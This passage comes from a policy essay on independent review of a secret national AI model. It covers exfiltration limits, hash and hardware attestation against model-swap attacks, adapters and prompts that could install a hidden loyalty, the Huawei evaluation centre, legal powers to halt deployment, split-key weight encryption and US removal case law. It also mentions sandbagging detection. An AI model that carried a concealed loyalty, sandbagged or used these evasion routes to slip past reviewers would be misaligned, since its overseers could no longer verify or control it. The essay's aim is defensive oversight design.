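Suppose the weights fill two terabytes and the hardware limits outgoing data to one gigabyte a day. A thief would need 2,000 days to copy them out, or 500 if he could compress the file to a quarter of its size. The 100,000 test conversations imagined earlier, at 1,000 words each, total about 0.6 gigabytes, so reviewers could take them out in a day. Activations are far larger. At 20 kilobytes per token, one layer's activations for a 50,000-token transcript would use up the day's allowance, so reviewers would have to analyse activations inside and take out only their findings.

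The added risk also depends on how many people already have access and how many copies exist. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, says company researchers sometimes still keep weights on their own hardware and laptops, although this is becoming less common. A classified program would presumably be stricter. But if it supplied the model to several agencies, it might have copies in several data centres, and a dozen reviewers in one of them would add little to the number of insiders.

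Reviewers might even make theft of the weights harder. Thiergart and colleagues want two people to authorise sensitive operations on the weights, and the National Security Agency adopted a similar rule for high-risk tasks after Edward Snowden's leaks. If one of the two worked for the reviewer, neither a spy in the program nor its director could copy or alter the weights alone. Splitting the decryption keys between the program and the reviewer would enforce the two-person rule technically.

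Part of the objection still holds, because reviewers learn secrets they could pass on. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) covers methods for improving models, some of which a person can reveal in a brief conversation or by letting someone see a screen. Limiting the data that leaves the building can't stop a reviewer from remembering what she read, and one who reads the training code will learn a lot. This risk is a reason to keep the review staff small and vet them thoroughly, but a poor reason to have no reviewer, since the program's own engineers know the same secrets and outnumber the reviewers.

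### Matching the examined model to the one in use

A program could also show its reviewers a clean model and use a different one. Banerjee and Aarne call this kind of substitution a model swap attack, in which someone trains a poisoned model separately and puts it in place of the legitimate weights. They warn that senior leaders can often override security controls, so the people most able to order a swap may be the ones the reviewers are meant to check.

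The basic defence is a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and with a good formula nobody knows a practical way to make two files that share one. The reviewer hashes the weights it examined and, later, the weights in use. If

$$H(W_{\text{examined}}) = H(W_{\text{in use}})$$

then the files are the same. A hash gives away nothing useful about the weights, so a reviewer could publish it even for a secret model.

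The hard part is confirming that a hash comes from the weights in use, since a program that had swapped the model could send the old hash again. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023), a proposal for a public trust to manage training data, suggests that the company supplying the computers check the hash when the developer loads the model. This doesn't work if the developer owns the computers, as a classified program probably would.

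The proposal's fallback is to send the same queries to both models and compare the probabilities they give for the next word, which requires the reviewer to have access to a trusted copy. Developers sometimes add noise to a model's answers to make it harder to imitate, and this also makes the comparison less precise. A narrow loyalty also might not show up in answers to ordinary queries.

Hardware can supply the hash without relying on the program's word. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) sets out the steps for a public agency that uses AI to help judge grant applications. When the system starts, the processor hashes the software, the weights, the instructions given to the model and the security settings, and chains these into one measurement, *M*. It then signs the measurement with a key that traces back to the chip's manufacturer:

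$$A = \text{Sign}(M \,\|\, \text{random number} \,\|\, \text{time})$$

The random number is new each time, so nobody can pass off an old report as a current one. An independent body compares the report with a list of approved hashes, which the agency has already signed and logged publicly so that it can't quietly change what counts as approved.

In 2025, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimated that this technology was one to four years from practical use and left open whether existing AI chips could be made secure enough. In March 2026, Thiergart and colleagues still found gaps. Memory protection on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depends on a separate processor, and the makers of commercial chips don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. That matters a great deal when the party under suspicion owns the building and has physical access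 to the chips. Seals on the machines and surprise visits would help.

These checks also slow the model down. According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), the extra computing will probably limit them to a few critical systems, but a national model would surely be one of those. Another approach, in *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), relies on mathematics instead of trusted chips. The operator supplies a proof that the examined weights produced a given answer, and anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights. Producing the proof takes far more computing than producing the answer, so for a frontier model this approach looks better suited to spot checks.

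Even a perfect hardware report covers only the machine that produced it, so the program could run the approved model on that machine and a disloyal one on another. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) suggests combining signed receipts for everything a set of chips has done, which can prove that those chips did nothing else. To use this method, a reviewer would need a full inventory of the program's chips and should check it against purchase records and electricity use.

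Fine-tuning changes the hash, so approval of one version can't carry over to the next. If the program updated its model every week, a full audit each time would be impossible. The reviewer could instead read the new fine-tuning data, compare the model's activations before and after the update, and repeat its main tests. It would still need a full audit after each major stage of training and whenever enough small updates had accumulated. Otherwise someone could install a loyalty through a series of updates, each too small to attract attention.

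### Same weights, different behaviour

A model's behaviour also depends on things outside its weights. One is the system prompt, the standing instructions that the operator puts before every conversation. An instruction to treat any request from the director's office as already authorised would make the model serve the director without any change to the weights. Another is the set of tools the model can use. A model that could only answer questions during the inspection might be able to search personnel files or send orders when in use, and a search tool could feed it slanted documents.

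Add-on weights, often called adapters, are harder to notice. The operator trains a small set of extra numbers and combines them with the main weights when the model runs. In one common method, a table of weights *W* in the model becomes

$$W' = W + BA$$

where *B* and *A* are two much thinner tables. If *W* has 10,000 rows and 10,000 columns, it holds 100 million numbers. If *B* has only eight columns and *A* only eight rows, together they hold 160,000, or 0.16% as many. The file containing *W* doesn't change, so its hash still matches. An operator could load the adapter for a single user and remove it an hour later.

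A reviewer therefore has to test and approve the whole configuration, including prompts, tools, adapters and the software that decides which users get which version. The grant-evaluation design partly does this by hashing the instructions and settings along with the weights. But the hash of a search tool doesn't cover the documents it will find next month, and an agency that rewrote its prompts every day would need a new approval every day. A workable compromise might be to fix the core instructions, let agencies vary the rest, and log every variation for the reviewer to read. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* lists as unsolved the related problem of ensuring that required filters and other additions stay attached to a model in use.

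### The Huawei centre

Britain spent most of a decade on a similar problem of matching the code examined to the code in use. The Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) opened in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in November 2010 to look for security flaws in the Chinese company's telecoms equipment. Huawei owned the centre, but its staff of about 40 had to hold the clearance that Britain requires of its intelligence officers. In 2018 they moved into a building that both the government and Huawei considered secure enough for the work, and Huawei approved the site to hold all of the company's source code. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, chaired an oversight board that reported every year.

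The staff could read source code, the instructions that programmers write, but network equipment runs binaries, the machine-readable files built from it. To confirm that they had read the right code, the staff had to build it themselves and get an equivalent binary. They first tried in 2011 and couldn't, because Huawei's headquarters had been extracting only part of the code, according to the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2020*. Huawei agreed in December 2016 to hand over everything, and seems to have done so from 2017. The staff then matched one product, but no British operator could install that version, because it depended on other versions that the operators' networks couldn't accommodate.

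The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2019* said that nobody could be confident the examined code was the code running in British networks until Huawei fixed its build process. Build machines contained leftovers from earlier products, some tools could turn the same code into different binaries, and components with the same version number differed significantly. By the end of 2019 the staff had matched eight builds, but each match was still a special project rather than a routine result of how Huawei made its software.

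In 2018 the staff completed 39 product evaluations and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other issues, but the board still offered only "limited assurance" that Britain could manage the risks. Bad engineering was enough to prevent the matching, and the National Cyber Security Centre did not believe that Chinese state interference had caused the defects.

The centre also depended on Huawei for what it examined. Outside auditors were satisfied with its independence, but the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Annual Report 2021* records that six of nine hardware deliveries in 2020 were late, though this did not harm the work. More worryingly, a contractual matter limited the government's choice of products to inspect. In July 2020, after new American trade restrictions on Huawei, the National Cyber Security Centre doubted that it could still vouch for some products and advised operators to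 stop buying them.

Matching the examined model to the one in use is simpler than matching source code to software, because the program can run the exact file the reviewer examined, with no build step in between. Comparing hashes could quickly settle what took the Huawei centre years. It is still hard to confirm that the training records match the weights, because a reviewer can't retrain a frontier model to check that the data they were shown produced the weights in use. A program could also hand over incomplete records, as Huawei did with its code, perhaps without bad intent. The reviewer should therefore take records directly from the program's storage and check them against hashes logged during training.

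Multiple versions of the model would also be a problem. In 2019 the centre had to analyse five versions of Huawei's 5G base station for four operators. If government agencies each adapted a national model to their own work, reviewers would face the same burden unless they could insist on one main version and a short list of permitted variants.

The Huawei case also shows that a mismatch doesn't prove bad faith, so a director with something to hide could blame untidy records for years. A reviewer could guard against this by treating any unexplained mismatch as a failed inspection. But Huawei had a reason to accept inspections, because it wanted to keep selling equipment in Britain. A government program has no such customer to lose, so its reviewer would need some other way to ensure that failing an inspection has consequences.

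## What powers could stop a deployment?

A reviewer who finds something wrong with a model still has to get the program to stop. The American government began using the power to stop deployments by companies on June 12, 2026, when the Commerce Department applied export controls that forced Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models out of public access. Two weeks later, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners. According to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the administration acted without explicit authority from Congress. With a classified national model, the government would have to restrain itself, so someone outside the program would need the power to stop it. Congress could choose among six powers, listed below from weakest to strongest.

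| Power | If the reviewer says no | If the reviewer says nothing | How the executive can get past it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice | The program may go ahead | The program may go ahead | Ignore it |
| A report that must reach others unaltered | The program may go ahead, but others know of the objection | The program may go ahead | Accept the political cost |
| A compulsory waiting period | The program waits, then may go ahead unless someone else stops it | The same | Wait, or declare an emergency |
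| A ban on spending until a condition is met | No money for deployment | No money for deployment | Find other money, use a waiver or persuade Congress |
| Required consent | Deployment is illegal | Deployment is illegal | Change the law, win in court or break the law |
| A technical lock | The model won't run | The model won't run | Get enough keys, or use an unlocked copy |

The power to advise is enough when leaders are honest and the model is faulty, but it is useless against a director who ordered the fault. Reviewers could at least send an unaltered report to people other than the director, much as the Pentagon's weapons testers report to Congress as well as to their own secretary. But those people would need clearances and some power of their own to act on the report.

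Running a finished model costs far less than training it, so a program could probably pay for a small secret deployment out of another budget. A spending ban should cover computers and staff as well as anything labelled deployment. Requiring consent avoids that problem, but it is still a legal rule that somebody must be able to enforce, while a lock works even if nobody goes to court.

### What silence should mean

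Suppose a board of five needs three votes to act. If the law lets a model run unless the board objects, a president can block any objection by leaving three seats empty. If the model instead needs the board's approval to run, those vacancies keep it off, which gives the president a reason to fill them. The choice of default matters more than most other details because delay and neglect are easier for a president than an open fight with a reviewer.

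American arms exports follow the permissive rule. The president must notify Congress 30 days before concluding a large sale, or 15 days for NATO members and a few other allies, and may then go ahead unless Congress has passed a law against it. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2026) notes that a congressional recess doesn't pause the notice period. An AI program under the same rule could reduce the time for review by giving notice at the start of the August recess, or by handing over its training records on day 29. The proposed nuclear agreement with Saudi Arabia would similarly take effect after a 90-day review unless Congress enacts a disapproval, according to *Merkley, Markey Announce Joint Resolution of Disapproval on U.S.-Saudi Nuclear Deal* (2026), from Senator Jeff Merkley's office.

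If deployment is forbidden until a reviewer approves it, a reviewer who dislikes the program, or is merely slow, can stop it without giving a reason. The U.S. Supreme Court's *INS v. Chadha* (1983) recounts how Congress once created this problem for itself. From 1940 the attorney general could let certain deportable immigrants stay unless both Houses objected. In 1948 Congress changed the rule to require both Houses to approve each case. A year later the House Judiciary Committee called this "not workable" because there were many thousands of cases a year. In 1952 Congress went back to letting the decisions stand unless it objected, but now an objection from one House was enough.

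A national model might need a dozen major decisions a year, so the number of cases would be manageable, but stalling could still be a problem. One answer is to forbid deployment by default but give the reviewer a deadline, perhaps 30 days after it gets complete access, to approve the model or refuse in writing with reasons. If it did neither, the decision would pass to a second body, such as a court, and not back to the program. Days when the program was withholding records wouldn't count toward the deadline.

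### Which decisions need approval

The program's lawyers will read the definition of deployment very closely, and the War Powers Resolution of 1973 shows the risk of leaving a key term undefined. The resolution forbids by default, since a president who sends forces into hostilities without authorisation must withdraw them after 60 days unless Congress approves. But it doesn't define "hostilities". Just Security's *What the Iran War Reveals About the War Powers Resolution* describes how presidents of both parties have used that gap. In 2011 the Obama administration argued that its air strikes in Libya no longer counted as hostilities, partly because no American ground troops were at risk. On May 1, 2026, President Trump told Congress that hostilities with Iran had ended with the April ceasefire, although the US Navy was still blockading Iran and had fired on a ship.

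A program could similarly say that a model was only "in testing" while it wrote most of the program's code. The law should therefore list the events that need approval:

- First internal use, meaning any work the program relies on, including code or training text for the next model. Tests on sealed machines would be exempt.
- New permissions, such as access to another network, a new tool or a new group of users.
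- Retraining, or any other change to the weights. Small updates could get the lighter checks described earlier, with a full review once they added up.
- Military use, even of a model already approved for office work, because a disloyal model with weapons could do harm that nobody could reverse.

The arms export law offers a useful precedent for retraining. If a weapon becomes more capable between the notice to Congress and delivery, the president must report the upgrade at least 45 days before delivery. Upgrades above certain dollar values need a new notice, as if they were separate sales.

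### Emergency overrides

Any government would reasonably want an exception for emergencies. If an enemy were shutting down power stations, a 30-day wait would keep the best defensive model idle. But the exception could become routine. For an arms sale, the president can skip the waiting period without anyone else's agreement by declaring an emergency and sending Congress a detailed justification. In May 2019 Secretary of State Mike Pompeo did this for 22 transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. His successor, Antony Blinken, did it for Ukraine and Israel. In March 2026 alone, Marco Rubio declared emergencies for sales to four countries.

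An override for a national model should cover one named use and expire, perhaps after 14 days. The Center for American Progress recommends comparable safeguards for the opposite power, a president's temporary restriction of a company's model. Those safeguards are mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional override.

An expiry date on an override does little if the president can restart the countdown. When American strikes on Iran resumed in July 2026, Trump said they were a new conflict with a new 60-day countdown, according to *As Trump Renews Assault on Iran, Dems Prepare Another War Powers Resolution* (2026), from Representative Larson's office. The Reagan administration did much the same in 1987 and 1988 by treating at least ten months of clashes with Iran as separate incidents. A second override should therefore need the reviewer's consent, even if the president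 says the emergency is new.

Some effects also last after an override ends. In 14 days a model could write training data that passed its loyalty on to a successor. The override should therefore never cover training new models or changing the reviewer's access.

### Why Congress can't keep a simple veto

*Chadha* bars Congress from keeping the decision for itself by letting one House, or one committee, veto a deployment. The case concerned Chadha, a student from Kenya whose American visa expired in 1972. An immigration judge found that deporting him would cause extreme hardship and suspended the deportation. In December 1975, days before its time to object ran out, the House voted to deport him and five others. Members had no printed text in front of them and held no debate or recorded vote.

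Seven of the nine justices sided with Chadha. The Court reasoned that the House had in effect made law, because without the veto only a new statute could have forced the attorney general to deport him. The Constitution lets Congress make law only by passing the same measure in both Houses and sending it to the president. If he vetoes it, Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each House to override him.

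*Chadha* also casts doubt on concurrent resolutions, which both Houses pass but the president never receives. The War Powers Resolution lets Congress use them to order troops home, and Congress first tried this in 2026. On June 23, the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a House resolution directing Trump to end the war with Iran. The White House replied that the resolution had no force of law, according to Zengerle's *US Senate joins House in voting to halt Iran war, rebuking Trump* (2026). The next day the Senate rejected a similar measure that would have been binding if enacted, according to Roll Call's *Trump informs Congress of renewed military action against Iran* (2026). Two weeks after the June 23 vote, American forces were striking Iran again. The Jerusalem Post's *US Senate rejects resolution curbing Trump's Iran war powers* reports that the Senate also defeated another House-passed resolution,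 51 to 48.

In *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran*, Anderson (2026) argues that such votes still matter legally. Presidents defend their war powers partly by saying that Congress has long accepted them, and a recorded objection weakens that argument. It may also make judges more willing to hear a case. But a lawsuit could take months, and the model would be running in the meantime.

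*Chadha* leaves Congress two lawful options. Congress could adopt a "report and wait" rule, which would give it time to pass an ordinary law before a deployment decision takes effect. The Court distinguished such rules from the House's veto in a footnote. Congress could also ban deployment in advance and require a new law to lift the ban for each model. Either House could then block a model by not passing that law, which is close to the veto the Court struck down but follows the ordinary lawmaking process. A president might still claim that, as commander-in-chief, he needs no permission for military use.

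The Court struck out the veto but left the attorney general's power to suspend deportations in place, partly because the statute said that its other provisions should survive if any one was struck down. If Congress authorised a national model subject to a check that a court later rejected, the program could likewise keep its powers without the check. The law authorising the model should therefore say that permission to deploy ends if a court strikes down the requirement for the reviewer's consent.

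### The record on arms sales

Arms sales provide decades of evidence about what a waiting period does. Congress gave itself the power to block them in 1974, at first by concurrent resolution. In 1986, after the Supreme Court's decision in *Chadha*, it changed the law to require a joint resolution, which the president can veto. He then needs the support of only 34 of the 100 senators to go ahead. By December 2024, members had introduced 171 concurrent and 127 joint resolutions of disapproval, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Fact Sheet* (2024). None has blocked a sale, though the one that became law, in 1985, led President Reagan to postpone a sale to Jordan.

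The total exaggerates the number of real fights, since senators introduced about 60 of the resolutions on one day in September 1976. Still, Congress lost the serious ones too:

| Year | Proposed sale | What Congress did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1981 | Radar aircraft and missiles to Saudi Arabia | The House objected, 301 to 111; the Senate did not, 48 to 52 | The sale survived after Reagan made written commitments |
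| 1986 | Missiles to Saudi Arabia | Both Houses objected, 73 to 22 and 356 to 62 | Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the Stinger missiles; the Senate fell one vote short of overriding him |
| 2019 | 22 emergency transfers to the Gulf and Jordan | The Senate passed 22 resolutions and the House three of them | Trump vetoed the three, and the Senate failed to override him |
| 2026 | Bombs and bulldozers to Israel, about $450 million | The Senate rejected two resolutions, 40 to 59 and 36 to 63 | The resolutions failed |

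The 2026 figures come from Senator Edward Markey's office (2026) and from Zengerle's *US Senate Republicans back Trump military sales to Israel* (2026).

The waiting period does seem to have some effect. Reagan dropped the Stingers, and presidents may never propose the sales they expect to lose. Much of the bargaining happens before the formal notice. The State Department shows planned sales to the relevant committees 20 to 40 days earlier, and it generally doesn't proceed while a member has a serious objection, though it legally could. This custom seems to have influenced more sales than the formal power. But it depends on an administration that wants good relations with Congress, and few people could pressure the president over a secret model because few would know it existed.

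Control of money has worked somewhat better. In 2016 members of Congress objected to using American military aid to pay for Pakistan's F-16 fighters. The administration told Pakistan to use its own money, and the offer lapsed when Pakistan missed the deadline. Anderson gives a similar example from Trump's first term, when majorities in both chambers opposed American involvement in Yemen's war. They couldn't override his veto, but they put some limits into later defence bills, and he had to accept those limits to get the rest of the bills.

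Conditions and waivers can undo the advantage of a spending ban. In 1985 Congress made delivery of the Saudi radar aircraft depend on certification that the 1981 commitments had been met, but it left that certification to the president. The foreign aid law also lets a president set aside the usual arms rules for up to $750 million of cash sales a year if he finds this vital to national security. A spending ban on a national model should leave certification to the reviewer and contain no such waiver.

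### Encrypted weights and split keys

A technical lock doesn't rely on the executive to obey the law. Encrypting the weights makes them useless without a key, and several people each hold a share of that key. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* covers several related designs, including one that splits the weights themselves among several parties. Splitting the key is simpler, and it need not require every holder to agree. In a *k*-of-*n* scheme, any *k* of the *n* holders can rebuild the key, while fewer than *k* learn nothing about it.

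Adi Shamir published the standard method in 1979. For a 3-of-5 lock, it hides the key in a parabola. Suppose the key is 7 and the parabola is

$$f(x) = 7 + 2x + x^2$$

Each of the five holders gets one of the parabola's values at *x* = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 15, 22, 31 and 42. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work out its value at zero, which is the key. The first three would calculate 3 × 10 − 3 × 15 + 22 = 7. Two holders can't find the key, because infinitely many parabolas pass through two points. Real keys are much longer, and the arithmetic uses remainders after division by a large prime number so that two shares reveal nothing about the key.

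If all five holders are independent of the president, at least three of them must agree before the model can run. Now suppose he replaces two of them with loyal people. He still can't open the lock alone, but he needs only one of the other three, and all three must refuse to stop him. If each had a 20% chance of giving in, independently of the others, the chance that at least one would is

$$1 - 0.8^3 \approx 49\%$$

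Once the president replaces a third holder, he can open the lock whenever he likes, and the remaining two can't prevent it. If two holders are loyal to him, a 4-of-5 lock is safer, because he would need two of the other three, and his chance of opening it falls to about 10%. But if two shares were lost, nobody could unlock the weights again.

The shares should not pass automatically to whoever takes over a holder's job. Instead, at least three existing holders should have to create new shares together, so that two loyal holders couldn't install a third by themselves.

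Whoever creates the key could also keep a copy. *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) demonstrates a way to avoid this: several sites build a joint key, and no site ever holds the whole secret. The sites used it to fit a survival model for lymphoma, and each coefficient was within two trillionths of the unencrypted result. Every site must take part in decryption, so one refusal or lost share would block it. The method was demonstrated on a small statistical model, but a lock on a frontier model would need only the joint key, not the encrypted calculations.

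All of this fails if the program kept an unencrypted copy. It could run that copy without asking anyone, and the holders might never know. Such copies are easy to get because staff save readable checkpoints during ordinary training. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that chips encrypt the weights during training, so that no readable copy leaves them. But the program would own the chips and could attack them physically. The proposal also lets researchers train and evaluate the model in a secure environment without approval, so a program could use a locked model there to help build the next one. The paper presents the lock as a way to delay or control deployment, not as a complete safeguard.

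Decrypting the model's weights can also create an unencrypted copy. The hardware would have to keep the decrypted weights inside it, erase the key after a fixed period, and then require the key holders' approval again.

The power to stop a deployment could be shared with foreign key holders, whom a president can't dismiss. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* would give each founding country part of the encrypted weights and access to kill switches in the data centres. With split weights, the model can't run unless the countries combine their parts, whereas a kill switch works only if someone uses it in time. According to Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, a main aim of such a project is to make it harder for the leading country to slide into dictatorship. But few governments would give allies a veto over a purely national model,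 and the host country's soldiers could always occupy the data centres.

### Could a veto cost a country its lead?

A government that built a national model to beat a rival would see a veto as a handicap. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites the US-China commission's call for a program "racing to" advanced AI as a sign that Washington may seek more control over development. If China had no comparable reviewer, it could catch up while an American model waited for approval. The delays would also add up, because each model helps to build the next. A program that trained four generations in a year and waited 30 days before using each one would lose 120 days, which could be its whole lead.

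Much of this delay is avoidable. If reviewers work alongside the program during training and need only five more days at the end, the loss falls from 120 days to 20. The program can also keep using the last approved model while it waits. The Trump administration, which has promised to do whatever it takes to lead in AI, accepted a short delay when it approved a broad launch of GPT-5.6 on July 8, 12 days after the limited release. This is encouraging, but some partners were already using the model by then, and a search for a secret loyalty would probably take longer.

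Who benefits from rapid deployment also depends on whom the model serves. If a foreign service had sabotaged it, rapid deployment would help the rival. If the president had ordered that the model be loyal to him, he would gain an advantage over his own country. But this argument holds only if the reviewer is right, and current methods make many mistakes. The British testers who looked for sandbagging wrongly accused all three honest models in their first round. A reviewer with similar methods and an absolute veto could hold back a sound model for months. Reviewers who refuse a deployment should therefore state their evidence and what would answer it, and the program should be able to appeal.

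The objection is hardest to answer when a rival is close behind, the reviewer has found something odd but can't explain it, and the program wants to use the model to train its successor. An emergency override like the one described above wouldn't allow that training. Someone would have to weigh a possible loss of the lead against a possible hidden loyalty in the model, without a good estimate of either. A president may know more about the rival than any reviewer does, but he should not make the decision if he ordered the loyalty.

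## Can US law protect a reviewer from the president it checks?

If a president may have ordered the model's loyalty himself, reviewers who refuse a deployment need to be able to keep their jobs. Congress used to protect board members by giving them fixed terms and letting the president dismiss them only for a stated cause, such as neglect of duty. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (June 29, 2026), the Supreme Court ended that option for most boards with real power. Congress can still choose where to place a reviewer, but every placement has a drawback.

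| Reviewer | Could it block a deployment? | Could the president dismiss it at will? |
|---|---|---|
| Board in the executive branch with a veto | Yes | Probably |
| Official under a department head | Only while the department head agrees | Unsettled |
| Purely advisory body | No | Perhaps not |
| Agency of Congress | No | Probably not |

### The ruling in *Slaughter*

In March 2025 President Trump fired the two Democrats on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. The law allowed him to remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". He alleged none of these, and told them only that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. One of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued. The Supreme Court had upheld this clause in 1935, in *Humphrey's Executor*, after Franklin Roosevelt fired a conservative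 commissioner appointed by Herbert Hoover.

Chief Justice John Roberts, writing for six of the nine justices, overruled the 1935 decision. He argued that the Constitution gives "the executive power" to one president and tells him to see that the laws are faithfully executed. No president can do this alone, so officers use his power on his behalf, and if he couldn't fire them, they could use it against his wishes. Roberts concluded that Congress may not limit such dismissals, and he read a 1789 debate in the First Congress as evidence that the founders agreed. The FTC writes binding rules, decides cases against companies and sues them in court, and Roberts counted all three as executive power.

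Roberts also made an argument about democratic accountability, which applies to a reviewer of a national model as much as to the FTC. Voters can remove a president but not a commissioner, and when several people share a decision, each can blame the others. He wrote that protection from the president doesn't keep politics out either, because an agency that needn't fear the president tends to defer to Congress. Justice Neil Gorsuch added that William Humphrey, the commissioner in the 1935 case, was a former congressman whose main qualifications for the job seem to have been party loyalty and connections to a lumber industry that the FTC had investigated. If a board with the same protection refused to release a defensive model and an enemy then shut down the power stations, voters could punish only the president, who had wanted to release the model.

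This is a good argument, but it depends on voters being able to see what the president did. Roberts quoted Alexander Hamilton on the public's need to discover "with facility and clearness" the misconduct of the people it trusts, but the public could discover very little about a classified program. The argument also assumes that the president or his party will face a fair election, which a secretly loyal model might help him avoid. Bednar (2026), in *Slaughter's Silence*, adds that the public doesn't seem to regard presidential control as a source of accountability. But the founders saw secrecy and speed as advantages of having a single president, so a defender of the ruling could say that a secret program is exactly where he should be in charge.

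Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting with two colleagues, replied that the Constitution never mentions a general power of removal, and that Congress and more than a dozen presidents had built the government around the older rule. She wrote that other safeguards fail without removal protection. For example, even if a law reserves seats for both parties, a president can fire everyone from the other party, as Trump had just done at the FTC.

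Even judges who agreed with her might rule against an AI reviewer. In a footnote, she accepted that courts could still step in if Congress stopped a president from carrying out his own constitutional functions in areas such as war or foreign affairs, and a secret military model falls squarely within those areas.

### Officials below the top rank

Roberts did not decide whether Congress can protect judges of specialised courts such as the Tax Court from dismissal, though The Regulatory Review's *Article II Removal Power and the Roberts Court's Reckless Hubris* considers their prospects dim if his reasoning applies to them. He also did not address "inferior officers", who use significant government authority but work under a superior whom the president appointed with the Senate's consent. Since 1886 the Court has let Congress protect some of them from dismissal.

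Bednar thinks *Slaughter* is best read as leaving that older rule in place, because the case concerned only officials at the top of an agency. But he points out that Roberts wrote about the president's "subordinates", a word that could cover almost everyone in the executive branch. In earlier opinions, Roberts had written that the rulings cast no doubt on the ordinary civil service, but he gave no such reassurance in *Slaughter*.

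Congress might therefore try making the reviewer an inferior officer. For example, the secretary of energy could appoint a chief model inspector and be allowed to dismiss her only for cause. Even if the courts accepted this, her decisions could not be final. In *United States v. Arthrex* (2021), the Supreme Court held that patent judges, as inferior officers, could not issue decisions that no superior could review, and it gave their agency's director the power to review those decisions. By the same reasoning, the energy secretary would have to be able to lift any block the inspector imposed, and the president could fire a secretary who refused to do so.

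This arrangement is still better than nothing. An inspector who can't easily lose her job may write a more honest report, and the secretary would have to overrule her in writing, which creates a record for Congress. But while her right to object would be protected, she would have no real veto.

### Why governors of the Federal Reserve kept their protection

On the same day as *Slaughter*, the Supreme Court decided *Trump v. Cook* (2026), which concerned Trump's attempt to dismiss Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Trump had cited allegations that she committed mortgage fraud before taking office. By a 5–4 vote, the Court let her stay while her lawsuit continued and held that Congress may protect governors from dismissal without cause.

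The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) sets out the mostly historical reasoning. The First Congress created a national bank that the government partly owned, but its directors answered only to private stockholders. A similar second bank followed. Roberts took this as proof that the founders wanted to keep monetary policy away from politicians, and held that the Federal Reserve continues that tradition. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, in dissent, saw "serious tension" with *Slaughter*. The Federal Reserve can impose penalties on banks, which looks a lot like executive power.

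To be protected from removal by the president, a reviewer of AI models would need a comparable historical precedent, and the best candidate has already failed in court. The Coinage Act of 1792 had the chief justice and several senior officials attend a yearly test of the US Mint's gold and silver coins. If the metal fell too far below the legal standard, the responsible Mint officers lost the right to hold their posts. Like a review of AI models, this was a technical inspection of a government program, done partly by an outsider. Slaughter and the dissenters cited this inspection board, but Roberts answered that the president could have removed the chief justice from the board, though not from the bench.

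*Cook* is more useful on procedure. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, the Court required at least some explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. It also rejected the idea that a president can claim "cause" merely because he would find someone else more congenial, and confirmed that a judge can keep a governor in office during a lawsuit.

Whether a fired reviewer stays in office during her lawsuit could matter more than the final judgment. Slaughter waited 15 months for a decision, and the Supreme Court kept her out of office for most of that time. A program that trained a new model every three months would have finished five in the same period. If a reviewer's protection is valid at all, the law should let her keep her office and her access until a court rules.

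### A reviewer that acts only on the government

Supporters of a strong reviewer can find some hope in *Slaughter*, where Roberts wrote that an agency exercises executive power when it carries out a mandate from Congress "against private parties". A reviewer of a national model would act only on a government program, and would not fine companies, sue anyone or write rules for citizens. The Court declined to define the limits of executive power, so a lawyer could argue that the reviewer's work falls outside that power.

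That argument would probably fail. Roberts did not say that acting against private parties is the only way to use executive power. *Slaughter* relies heavily on *Myers v. United States* (1926), which let the president fire the postmaster of Portland, Oregon, who ran a government service and did not regulate anyone.

The Merit Systems Protection Board is another unhelpful precedent. It hears appeals from federal employees against their agencies and can order an agency to reinstate a fired worker, so its decisions mostly bind the government. In May 2025 the Supreme Court nevertheless let Trump keep a dismissed member out of office, because he was likely to show that the board had considerable executive power. That emergency order was not a final judgment, and the board may still benefit if the Court makes an exception for bodies that act like courts.

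The history in *Slaughter* counts even more strongly against a reviewer who can block the model from running. Roberts recounts that most early state governors could act only with the consent of a council, and that the founders deliberately rejected this arrangement for the president. A board that must agree before the president's program can run its AI model looks very much like such a council.

Congress doesn't have to authorise or fund a national model, so it can arguably attach conditions if it does. This is a fair defence of requiring a reviewer's consent for the program, but it doesn't show that Congress can choose who gives that consent and then stop the president from dismissing them. Congress should therefore plan as if a president can fire any executive official who can block him.

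### Bodies that only advise

A reviewer that only advises is in a stronger legal position. The Supreme Court said that Congress may create independent agencies "to assist it with its functions", and contrasted the power to sue with powers "of an investigative and informative nature". A body that examined the model and reported its findings to Congress would fit that description well, provided it made no decisions.

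The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears many disputes about government agencies, had reached a similar conclusion in December 2025. It upheld Trump's dismissals of Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board and Cathy Harris from the Merit Systems Protection Board. The National Law Review reports that the majority suggested removal protection might survive only for "agencies with purely advisory functions", such as the US Commission on Civil Rights.

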